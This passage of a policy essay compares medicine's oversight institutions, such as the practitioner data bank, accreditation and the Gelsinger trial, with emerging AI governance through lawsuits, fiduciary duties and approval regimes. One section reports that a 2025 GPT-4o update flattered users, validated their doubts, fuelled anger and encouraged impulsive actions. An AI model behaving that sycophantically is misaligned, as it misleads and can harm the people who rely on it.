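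Harm can also be spread too widely for individual lawsuits to address. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of damaging people's critical thinking, among other things. If that is true, each person's loss is tiny and almost impossible to prove, although the total could be enormous. A state can seek penalties on everyone's behalf, but malpractice law offers no model for this because it deals with one patient at a time.

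On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking court action before any such harm occurs. The four nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction but not damages. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the potential for future harm.

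The nonprofits first have to show that they have lost something themselves. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. This argument could succeed, because in 2023 California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law on similar grounds.

The order the nonprofits want is a much bigger request. A judge would have to define "more capable", decide whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at chemistry qualifies, and, without any technical staff, supervise research at five companies. Before federal officials stopped research at Johns Hopkins, they sent inspectors and had a list of faults for the university to correct. The nonprofits are asking for a halt because, they argue, nobody yet knows how to correct the fault. I doubt a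 trial judge will grant the order in full.

States are asking for something narrower. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. An order for outside oversight would at least give the court experts to rely on and bring OpenAI closer to having a review board it could not overrule.

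OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". The second point is a fair objection to Florida's suit. The nonprofits' suit partly addresses it, because under an order against all five companies, no company would have to wait while the other four went ahead.

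## How medicine's institutions reinforce one another

Whoever makes a malpractice payment on a doctor's behalf, usually an insurer, must report it within 30 days to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal database, and must also notify the state licensing board. Any hospital where the doctor later applies to work must check the NPDB. A lawsuit can therefore influence whether a hospital in another state lets the doctor practise there years later.

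Heimer (2006), in *Responsibility in Health Care*, uses the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's term "double institutionalization" to describe part of how medicine's institutions reinforce one another. The term refers to a rule that one field makes for itself and that also gains the backing of the law. But Heimer, a sociologist, doubts that anybody coordinates the results. Legislatures, accreditors, insurers and professional societies all write rules for American medicine, and nobody makes those rules consistent, so they form a system only loosely.

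### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in 1986, largely to stop incompetent doctors from starting afresh in another state, and it opened in 1990. According to NPDB's *Chapter E*, state boards must report discipline, and accreditors must report negative findings about organisations. Hospitals must report any restriction longer than 30 days on a doctor's right to treat patients there. According to NPDB's *Hospitals*, hospitals must also report a doctor who gives up that right while under investigation or in return for not being investigated.

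Hospitals are the only health care organisations that federal law requires to consult the Data Bank. They must do so when a doctor applies to join the staff and every two years afterwards. If a hospital fails to check and a patient sues, the court presumes that the hospital knew whatever the Data Bank held about the doctor (FindLaw, *42 U.S.C. § 11135*). But the law leaves the hospital free to refuse the doctor, limit the procedures the doctor performs, or do nothing with the information.

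The Data Bank answered 14.9 million queries in 2024 (NPDB, 2025). Waters, Parsons and colleagues (2003), in *How useful is the information provided by the National Practitioner Data Bank?*, asked organisations about 1,639 answers that contained at least one report. More than 21% of these answers contained information that was new to the organisation, and the information changed its decision in more than 5% of cases. The effect is modest, but some organisations would have decided differently if they had relied on what doctors told them.

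Reporting is much less reliable than checking. *The role of the National Practitioner Data Bank in the credentialing process* (Waters, Warnecke and colleagues, 2006) found that 60% to 75% of reportable actions went unreported. Before the Data Bank opened, the government expected hospitals to file 5,000 reports a year on restricted doctors. By December 2007, almost half of American hospitals had never filed one, according to Public Citizen. More recently, GAO found that five veterans' medical facilities had not begun to consider whether to report seven of their staff.

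The rules also leave ways to avoid reporting. A hospital can suspend a doctor for 30 days without reporting it. NPDB's *Q&A* confirms that nobody has to report a payment made solely on behalf of a hospital, so a settlement that drops the doctor and names only the hospital stays off the doctor's record. According to NPDB's *Report to the Data Banks*, a hospital that substantially fails to report can lose, for three years, the legal immunity that protects it when it disciplines doctors. The low reporting rates suggest that few hospitals fear this.

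### Accreditors, insurers, journals and teachers

Accreditation has force because of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. A hospital must meet federal conditions before Medicare will pay it, and approval by the Joint Commission or another recognised accreditor normally counts as proof. If the accreditor finds serious faults, the government can send its own inspectors and ultimately stop paying. It seldom stops paying, because patients would suffer if their hospital closed. But few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so managers take even the vague requirement to have a process for ethical issues seriously.

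Malpractice insurers see claims from many hospitals, so they can notice patterns that no single hospital would. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying insurers' closed claims and found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were short of oxygen. The anaesthetists' professional society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and some insurers charged less to members who used the recommended equipment. Hospitals commonly require their doctors to carry insurance, so doctors cannot easily ignore an insurer's terms. Mello and colleagues found that greater liability does not seem to improve care, so perhaps the anaesthetists' success owed more to the information in the claims than to the threat of being sued.

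The main medical journals expect authors to state that an ethics review board approved their study, and editors can refuse a paper without that statement. Since 2005 many have also refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register publicly before enrolling patients. In 1966 Henry Beecher wanted editors to take on this kind of role. But editors see only the authors' description of the consent process, so this check has the same limits as ethics review at AI conferences.

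American medical schools must teach ethics to keep their accreditation, and states generally require American-trained doctors to have graduated from an accredited school. Raub (2000), a health department official, told the Senate that NIH would require training in research ethics from every clinical investigator it funded. NIH introduced this requirement after a teenager died in a trial that several institutions had already examined. The trainer issues a certificate, which proves attendance but not better conduct, and the funder or review board can refuse to consider an application without it.

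### What the reviewers knew about Jesse Gelsinger's trial

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, had a mild form of an inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia properly. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it, though it had put him in a coma in December 1998. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had put a working copy of the faulty gene into a disabled adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. They were looking for a safe dose, so they did not expect volunteers to benefit. On 13 September they infused the virus into the artery to his liver. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction to it.

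Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* gives the fullest account. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. By 1999 Genovo was paying the institute more than $4 million a year. In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make impartial decisions. The draft minutes of one meeting also include a question about how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the question does not appear in the final minutes. The committee let him keep his shares, without voting rights, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board.

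NIH's recombinant DNA committee approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Some members disliked risking the health of people who were only mildly ill and sending so much virus straight into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked the researchers to switch back to the liver, because the virus would travel there anyway and might do less damage elsewhere if it went directly, but nobody told the NIH committee about the change. That October NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, partly because it duplicated the FDA's work, according to Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office responsible for gene therapy.

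The team had first planned to treat dying newborns but chose mildly ill adults, partly on ethical advice. Arthur Caplan, a prominent bioethicist in Wilson's own department, favoured adults, who could give better informed consent than the parents of a dying baby. In the language of principlism, this gave respect for autonomy priority over beneficence, since the newborns had the most to gain. Steinbrook thinks either choice is defensible. But choosing adults exposed people with a manageable disease to a risk of death.

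Two institutional review boards also approved the trial, one at the university and one at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They probably knew less than they should have. Some earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough that, under the protocol, the researchers should have paused the study. Monkeys given a similar virus at much higher doses had died. The consent form did not mention these deaths, though it included one sentence about the financial interests of Wilson, Genovo and the university, a disclosure that was unusual at the time. Gelsinger's liver function on the day of the infusion was too poor for him to qualify.

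It is less clear how much the FDA knew. The agency complained afterwards that the researchers had not told it promptly about the liver reactions or the monkeys. Jesse's father, Paul Gelsinger, wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the FDA did know about the reactions. Both accounts can be true if the reports arrived late but before September 1999, in which case the agency missed a chance to stop the trial.

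Five bodies had reviewed and approved the trial or its sponsor's finances, but they relied heavily on the same researchers for information, so one omission could mislead several of them at once. They also failed to talk to one another, and the FDA, without the NIH committee's knowledge, reversed a precaution the committee had asked for.

### What followed his death

The researchers reported the death immediately. NIH alerted everyone it knew to be running gene therapy trials and asked all those using adenoviruses for their safety data. A working group then examined more than 70 trials with over 1,200 subjects. The request revealed that researchers had failed to report hundreds of serious adverse events to NIH, though Raub testified that the FDA had received its reports on time. The FDA could stop a trial. But NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000)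 explains that the FDA had to keep much of what it received confidential, whereas NIH could warn other researchers and the public. In December 1999 the FDA began sending NIH weekly notices.

In January 2000 the FDA formally stopped the trial and work under seven other applications from the institute, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. The agency later accused Wilson of six kinds of violation and began proceedings to disqualify him from research with experimental drugs. The university appointed an outside panel and, in May 2000, ended the institute's research on people. By 2005 the office that staffed the university's review boards had grown from five full-time employees to 23.

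Paul Gelsinger at first defended the doctors. He changed his mind in December 1999 at a public meeting of the NIH committee, where he learned that the treatment had never worked in anyone. The family sued the following September, alleging wrongful death, lack of informed consent and fraud, among other things, and settled in November 2000 on undisclosed terms. The committee could no longer approve or reject trials, but what Gelsinger learned at its public meeting led him to consult a lawyer.

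The Justice Department brought its own case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Because NIH had helped pay for the research, prosecutors could treat misleading reports to a review board, or a failure to obtain proper consent, as part of a false claim for federal money. In February 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where a co-investigator worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Under the other terms, set out in the Justice Department's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and had to complete training and then work under a monitor before returning to unrestricted research on people. Two colleagues accepted lighter restrictions.

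None of them admitted wrongdoing. The law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson, in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, observes that nobody examined the substance of the FDA's charges in detail, and that the terms may reflect the power of fraud investigations as much as what the researchers did. The payments were small for institutions of that size. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, James Wilson stood to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, although their price later collapsed.

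The rules changed more than the researchers' circumstances did. The NIH working group found that researchers could enrol patients before the recombinant DNA committee had discussed a trial, and recommended that local biosafety committees withhold approval until that discussion had taken place. The health department renamed its research protection office OHRP and moved it out of NIH, which funded much of the research the office oversaw. In 2003 the university barred researchers from running a trial if they held more than $10,000 in a public company sponsoring it, unless they could show compelling circumstances. A public database of gene therapy trials opened in 2004.

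These changes did not prevent the death of Ellen Roche at Johns Hopkins less than two years after Gelsinger's. But his death led to an investigation, sanctions and new rules, including rules for researchers who had no involvement in his case. Much of this happened because each institution could continue what another had started.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people too much. The case is far less serious than Gelsinger's, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision in unusual detail.

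OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that these newly added ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

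OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease should outweigh good results from automated tests and user trials. It launched, and its account does not identify who made the decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those results over its human testers.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published its full account on 2 May and promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, announce even small updates, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability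 as reasons to block a launch.

No outside body had to approve the update. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could have investigated it under consumer protection law, and an injured user could have sued, but only after the release. The European Union's rules for such models did not apply until that August. Even under the laws in force in 2026, OpenAI could probably release a similar update without having to report it. California's reporting rules cover catastrophic risks and certain deaths and injuries, but not excessive flattery alone.

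OpenAI did some things better than the University of Pennsylvania. It reversed the update within days and explained itself within a week, whereas Wilson and the university's best-informed officials were still refusing to discuss the Gelsinger case with Steinbrook more than eight years later. The difference is partly due to the stakes. People who face a wrongful death suit and a fraud investigation have good reason to keep quiet, so strong links between institutions can discourage candour.

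But in 1999 NIH could ask every registered researcher who used the same kind of virus for safety data, and researchers who broke its rules risked losing their funding. In 2025 nobody had comparable power to make other developers check their models for flattery, and nobody outside OpenAI had to confirm that it kept its promises. OpenAI does seem to have kept an important one when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour.

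### The links that AI has in 2026

AI development now has a version of several of these links, but most of them stop before they reach anyone who has to act.

| Link in medicine | Nearest equivalent for AI developers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, boards and insurers report to the Data Bank, and hospitals must consult it | Developers report serious incidents to authorities in California and the EU | No buyer, insurer or employer has to consult the reports |
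| Medicare pays hospitals that meet its conditions, usually shown by accreditation | Voluntary certificates; some conditions in government contracts | No dominant customer insists on a safety certificate |
| Insurers reward safer practice | Exclusions, and a few specialised policies | No general duty on frontier developers to carry liability insurance |
| Journals refuse studies without ethical approval | Ethics review at conferences | Developers can publish on their own websites |
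| Doctors need a degree that includes ethics | Many computing degrees include ethics | Developers can hire people without one |

Incident reporting has advanced the most. But California treats the reports as confidential, and its emergency office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The Data Bank is also closed to the public, but the people who decide whether a doctor may work can search it. A company choosing between two AI models has no similar way to look up their developers. It can search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports, but no law requires developers to contribute.

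Hospitals that use AI could become another source of reports. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors as surgeons review deaths, without assigning blame. Reviewers would preserve the clinician's question, the system's answer and the model version, and could take the problem to the vendor. The proposal relies on voluntary sharing. If the vendor had to tell its other customers about the problem, this would resemble NIH's alert after Gelsinger's death.

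Insurers have so far tended to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a business a reason to avoid AI or to demand that the developer cover its losses, but the developer doesn't learn from it which precautions would help. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying something closer to the anaesthetists' arrangement. It audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass. This may work for a customer service agent that gives the wrong refund, but is much less likely to work for the catastrophes that Anthropic has warned the whole insurance industry could not cover.

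Government contracts could do for AI some of what Medicare does for hospitals, but no general federal rule appears to require agencies to check a developer's incident record before buying a model.

Technical standards have begun to acquire legal force. NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI is voluntary, but under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a developer that substantially follows it and discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if the state's attorney general sues. This is double institutionalization in Bohannan's sense, and it gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. The law prohibits only a short list of uses, such as building a system to encourage suicide, so the defence matters little to developers that were unlikely to break it anyway.

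A Data Bank report follows a doctor from job to job, but AI development has no comparable register. If an executive overrides a safety team's warning and people get hurt, the executive's next employer may learn of it from the press, a lawsuit or the executive.

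## Whether the same institutions would suit AI development

Medicine's institutions might not work for AI companies if governments copied them. Doctors owe loyalty to their patients, who can usually refuse treatment, and many medical disputes can wait for a committee. AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders, may harm people who never used their products, and release new models every few weeks. But medicine's institutions also regulate drug companies, which never meet patients, and AI companies differ much less from drug companies than from doctors in some of these respects.

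### Loyalty to users

A fiduciary has to put another person's interests before their own. A doctor, for instance, may not choose a patient's drug because the manufacturer pays a commission. Mittelstadt lists the lack of such a duty in AI development as one of four differences between medicine and AI. He concedes that the approach based on principles could count as a success if AI ethics led to regulation creating fiduciary duties towards users.

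Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, had already proposed something similar for online services in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). Doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use what clients tell them against those clients. People also give sensitive information to websites, but they depend on terms of service that the company can change. Balkin would treat such companies as "information fiduciaries", which could not use people's information against them whatever the contract said. He also gave a constitutional reason, which was that American law lets the state stop a doctor from revealing a patient's secrets even though a stranger might have a free speech right to reveal them.

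Balkin would hold these companies to a lower standard than doctors. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), he points out that many of them fund their services by making money from data, and that people don't expect a search engine to warn them about their health. The companies' main obligation would be not to act like con artists, who win people's trust to get information and then betray them.

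Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that giving companies fiduciary duties to their users would work. Their main example is Facebook, whose directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. Because Facebook's money comes from advertisers, what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Facebook could also run its network without tracking people across the internet, whereas a doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat the patient. In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, they cite surveys suggesting that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know it collects data to classify their interests, so users can hardly have agreed to the relationship. They also worry that legislators would adopt the fiduciary label without addressing the companies' business model and market power.

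The conflict with shareholders is probably the weakest of these objections. Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute gave users a right to loyalty, directors who knowingly ignored it to raise profits would also breach their duty to the company. Tuch adds that financial firms have operated under comparable rules without this problem.

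But a legislature would have to pass the statute, because existing company law doesn't contain the duty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider harm to the wider economy, since sensible investors own shares in many companies. The Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, held that directors owe their duties to their own corporation and its stockholders, but noted that companies can choose to tailor those duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so to some extent by organising as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, but users cannot.

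A chatbot fits the fiduciary model better than Facebook does. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a company can become a fiduciary by implicitly undertaking to act in someone's interest, if that person reasonably relies on it. Developers do this by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned, and users respond by confiding in them for months. Khan and Pozen's point about expertise is also weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot that advises someone about a rash or a divorce gives individual judgement that a social network doesn't.

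Lange derives four duties from this relationship:

- Loyalty forbids a developer to sacrifice users' interests to keep them engaged. Acting under such a conflict is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, just as a trustee does wrong by investing a client's money in her own venture, even if the venture succeeds.
- Care requires the developer to look for harm that users can't see themselves, such as a delusion that deepens over weeks of agreeable conversation.
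- Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change a system that people rely on.
- Candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes in advance.

To meet the duty of loyalty, Lange would separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour. If a company cannot keep its interest in engagement from shaping the system, it has to stop the activity.

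OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows how these duties might apply. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Lange regards satisfaction ratings as an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. That can become disloyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. By that standard OpenAI was careless, but its quick reversal of the update is evidence against disloyalty.

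These duties have made little progress in legislation. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on Balkin's idea, but it did not become law. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a North Carolina "duty of loyalty" bill introduced in 2025 and shows no further action on it.

### People who never used the system

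More loyalty to users could harm other people, since a completely loyal assistant would help its user defraud a neighbour or build a weapon. Medicine limits clinicians' loyalty to patients for the same reason. In 1969 a patient in California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to, and nobody had warned her. The state's supreme court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

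That rule protects a person the therapist can identify. AI could also harm people whom nobody can identify beforehand, such as the victims of an epidemic that a model helped to start. Review boards are poorly suited to this danger. They protect study participants, who can refuse to take part, but a developer could not ask everyone its model might harm for consent. Under the federal regulation, the boards also should not consider the long-range effects of the knowledge gained.

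Balkin recognised that fiduciary duties don't cover people who have no relationship with the company. One of his examples is a business that uses an algorithm to choose among applicants. The algorithm may reject many suitable people while accepting few unsuitable ones, which is reasonable for a business with few places to fill. But other companies may reuse the same data and scores, and the rejections can affect a person for years. He calls this "algorithmic nuisance", and *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016) compares it to pollution, because the company leaves other people to bear the harm its activities cause.

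The comparison with pollution works well for harm that builds up gradually, because a court can order a factory to emit less smoke. Aviation and nuclear power are better precedents for a sudden catastrophe, which may leave nothing for a court to reduce. Legislatures have set up agencies to decide on everyone's behalf whether an aircraft is safe enough, rather than requiring consent from each household under a flight path. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the American aviation, nuclear and drug regulators as its models for approving frontier AI. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason not to rely on review boards or consent, but other institutions already deal with such harm.

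### The drug company as a model

Mittelstadt says strict regulation keeps private drug developers from sacrificing patients to profit. If he is right, that tends to support copying medicine's institutions in AI development. A drug company has shareholders and no patients of its own, so the public relies mainly on controls over the product, which don't require the company to be loyal to anyone.

American requirements for drug approval are older than principlism and developed after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad.

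Today a company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA, which can block the first trial on people. Researchers usually start with a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then test the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. FDA staff examine the results, typically for most of a year, and decide whether to approve the drug for particular uses. The company must keep reporting harm after approval.

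Shibu (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, wants AI to go through an approval process like the FDA's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the aviation regulator as a model. According to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, Amodei wants tests to be mandatory and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail them.

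| Step for a drug | Possible equivalent for a frontier model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance before the first trial on people | Approval before a large training run | The developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do |
| Trials on growing numbers of people | Safety tests, then release to a few users | Tests cannot measure the rate of a very rare disaster |
| Approval for particular uses | Approval for general release | The model has no single use whose benefits the regulator can weigh |
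| Reports of harm and withdrawal | Incident reports and withdrawal | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

General-purpose models pose a serious problem for a regulator because they have no single use against which to judge risk. A drug that kills one patient in a thousand may be acceptable for advanced cancer but not for hay fever. A general-purpose model may help one person write a letter and another attack a power station. Instead of judging a model by its use, the regulator could require particular safeguards for particular abilities, as developers' own safety frameworks already do.

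The regulator would also have to rely on arguments where the FDA can often rely on measured rates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government about large training runs and later submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already have to make such cases. The regulator could eventually require companies to get its approval before training, which would cover models that a company uses only internally.

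*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. The FDA has a milder version of this problem, because drug companies run and pay for most of the trials it considers. It copes by setting the rules for those trials, inspecting some of the sites and rejecting drugs when the evidence is poor. An AI regulator would therefore need expert staff and the power to refuse approval more urgently than it would need its own supercomputer.

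Even the FDA misses some risks. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An AI model could reach hundreds of millions of people much faster than a painkiller, so monitoring after release would matter at least as much as approval.

### A few companies and frequent releases

A review that takes most of a year makes little sense for a model that its developer will replace within months. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a faster system that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. A standards body funded by the developers and backed by the US government would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of entering the American market. Hassabis took the idea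 from Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight.

Developers would pay their own examiner, as companies do when they hire a commercial review board. But Hassabis wants most of the body's directors to be independent, and because there would be only one such body, a developer couldn't look for a more lenient one. Thirty days may still be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

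AI development should be easier to oversee because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas OHRP's few staff have thousands of institutions to watch. A regulator could place several people in each company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners who work inside the developers, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They could follow a model throughout its training and would already know a good deal about it when the company wanted to release it. Large training runs also take a lot of time and planning, which gives a regulator some notice.

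Smaller research decisions come too often for that kind of attention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that researchers register their plans in advance and that software screen them, which would be much faster than an institutional review board. The screening would mainly catch accidental violations. A researcher could still leave something out of the plan, and it is hard to predict from a plan what the research will lead to.

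The rules also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a measure used to decide which models need an audit, such as the computing power used in the first stage of training, may not work as well a year later. The AI Act relies on computing power too, but lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. Medical regulators also update their technical requirements without asking the legislature each time.

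International reach is a harder problem. A drug company needs approval in each market, and regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan have been aligning their requirements since 1990. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. The body could threaten to bar them from the American market, but that is a weak threat to a company that gives its model away. If such models catch up with the leading ones, regulators will lose the advantage of having few companies to watch.

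Medicine's institutions also took decades to develop. In the United States, 38 years passed between the first committee reviews at NIH and the Common Rule. Amodei worries that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to act. However, a government that starts now can borrow from existing institutions, and the European Union went from a list of AI principles to a law in force in just over five years.

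### From principles to law

The culture of bioethics may be harder to bring to AI development than its laws. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) credits Seger with the idea that AI principles can nurture a sense of responsibility among developers. Seger accepts that principles are a poor starting point for rules. "Do no harm", for example, seems too obvious to need saying and is too broad to settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die. But people who keep discussing a principle start to notice different problems and consider different solutions, and colleagues may shun someone who ignores it.

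Such a culture also makes rules work better. A doctor who believes in autonomy will check that the patient has understood the treatment, while one who thinks doctors know best will just get a signature. Seger therefore wants governments to combine regulation with efforts to change what developers value.

This is plausible, but Seger gives the medical principles too much credit for ending the era of "doctor knows best". American courts and review committees were requiring consent well before Beauchamp and Childress published their book. The principles may have helped doctors believe in a practice that others had already imposed on them.

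Google's experience suggests that culture can also produce principles. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Mittelstadt saw the protests as some cause for hope. In 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons, and no law or regulator prevented it from doing so.

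The European Union offers the best evidence that principles can lead to an institution. Its expert group published ethics guidelines in April 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The guidelines turned four principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and fairness. The Act's preamble refers to the guidelines, and its rules for high-risk systems address many of the same subjects.

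But much of the Act came from elsewhere. Its system of assessments, safety marks and market inspections follows older European law on products such as machinery. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that now matters most to frontier developers. Legislators added these rules during negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT made them more urgent. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2019 that the guidelines had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which were uses of AI that nobody should allow. The Act later banned several uses, including some forms of social scoring.

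The guidelines therefore seem to have given officials working on the Act a list of things to ask about, roughly as the Belmont Report did for gene therapy. Seger considers principles bad at this role. There is little sign that a change in developers' culture produced the Act, and officials at the Commission already knew how to regulate products. Principles have led to less elsewhere. Yilma notes that Britain and many African countries have published strategies or guidance without passing a comparable law.

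Yilma compares AI principles with earlier "Internet bills of rights", which governments, companies and campaigners wrote to protect people online. Many appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for an online Magna Carta in 2014, and the campaign produced a "Contract for the Web" in 2019. It appears to have faded since, as most of the others did. The main exception is Brazil's, which became law in 2014.

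Yilma attributes the failure of digital rights documents to the lack of an institution to continue the work and settle what their principles mean. These documents were often more specific than AI principles. Some spelled out rights to use encryption or remain anonymous, and some gave duties directly to technology companies. Clearer wording alone is therefore unlikely to make AI principles effective. Yilma suggests that UNESCO or the OECD could lead, but neither can compel a company to do anything.

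### Review without a standard

In June 2026 the United States briefly had something close to an approval system for frontier models, although Congress had not created one. President Trump set up a nominally voluntary testing programme by executive order. According to *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, the administration then withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

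The essay supports government action against catastrophic risks but says that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. Until the officials had a standard, they would have to refuse every request. A company refused without reasons also doesn't learn how to make its model safer.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, but AI has no agreed scale of danger. Without one, regulators don't know what to require, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts find it harder to decide who is liable. The framework would give federal agencies six months to publish such a scale. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours seriously considering an approval system, also recommends preparatory work before anyone applies such a system to frontier models.

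An agency under pressure to let products through may accept any company that submits the right documents. Mittelstadt cites research showing that people often follow ethical codes in letter rather than spirit, or treat them as checklists. Review boards seem to have drifted in the same direction, since their inspectors often find fault with paperwork.

Waiting for complete agreement on principles before setting up AI review would be a mistake. The review committees of the 1960s had no agreed code, and they could still reject a dangerous study. But their members were judging risks that doctors broadly understood, such as an injection of live cancer cells. AI examiners may have no comparable knowledge. If a developer gave them a thousand pages of test results, they could confirm that every page was in order and still not know whether the model was safe to release.
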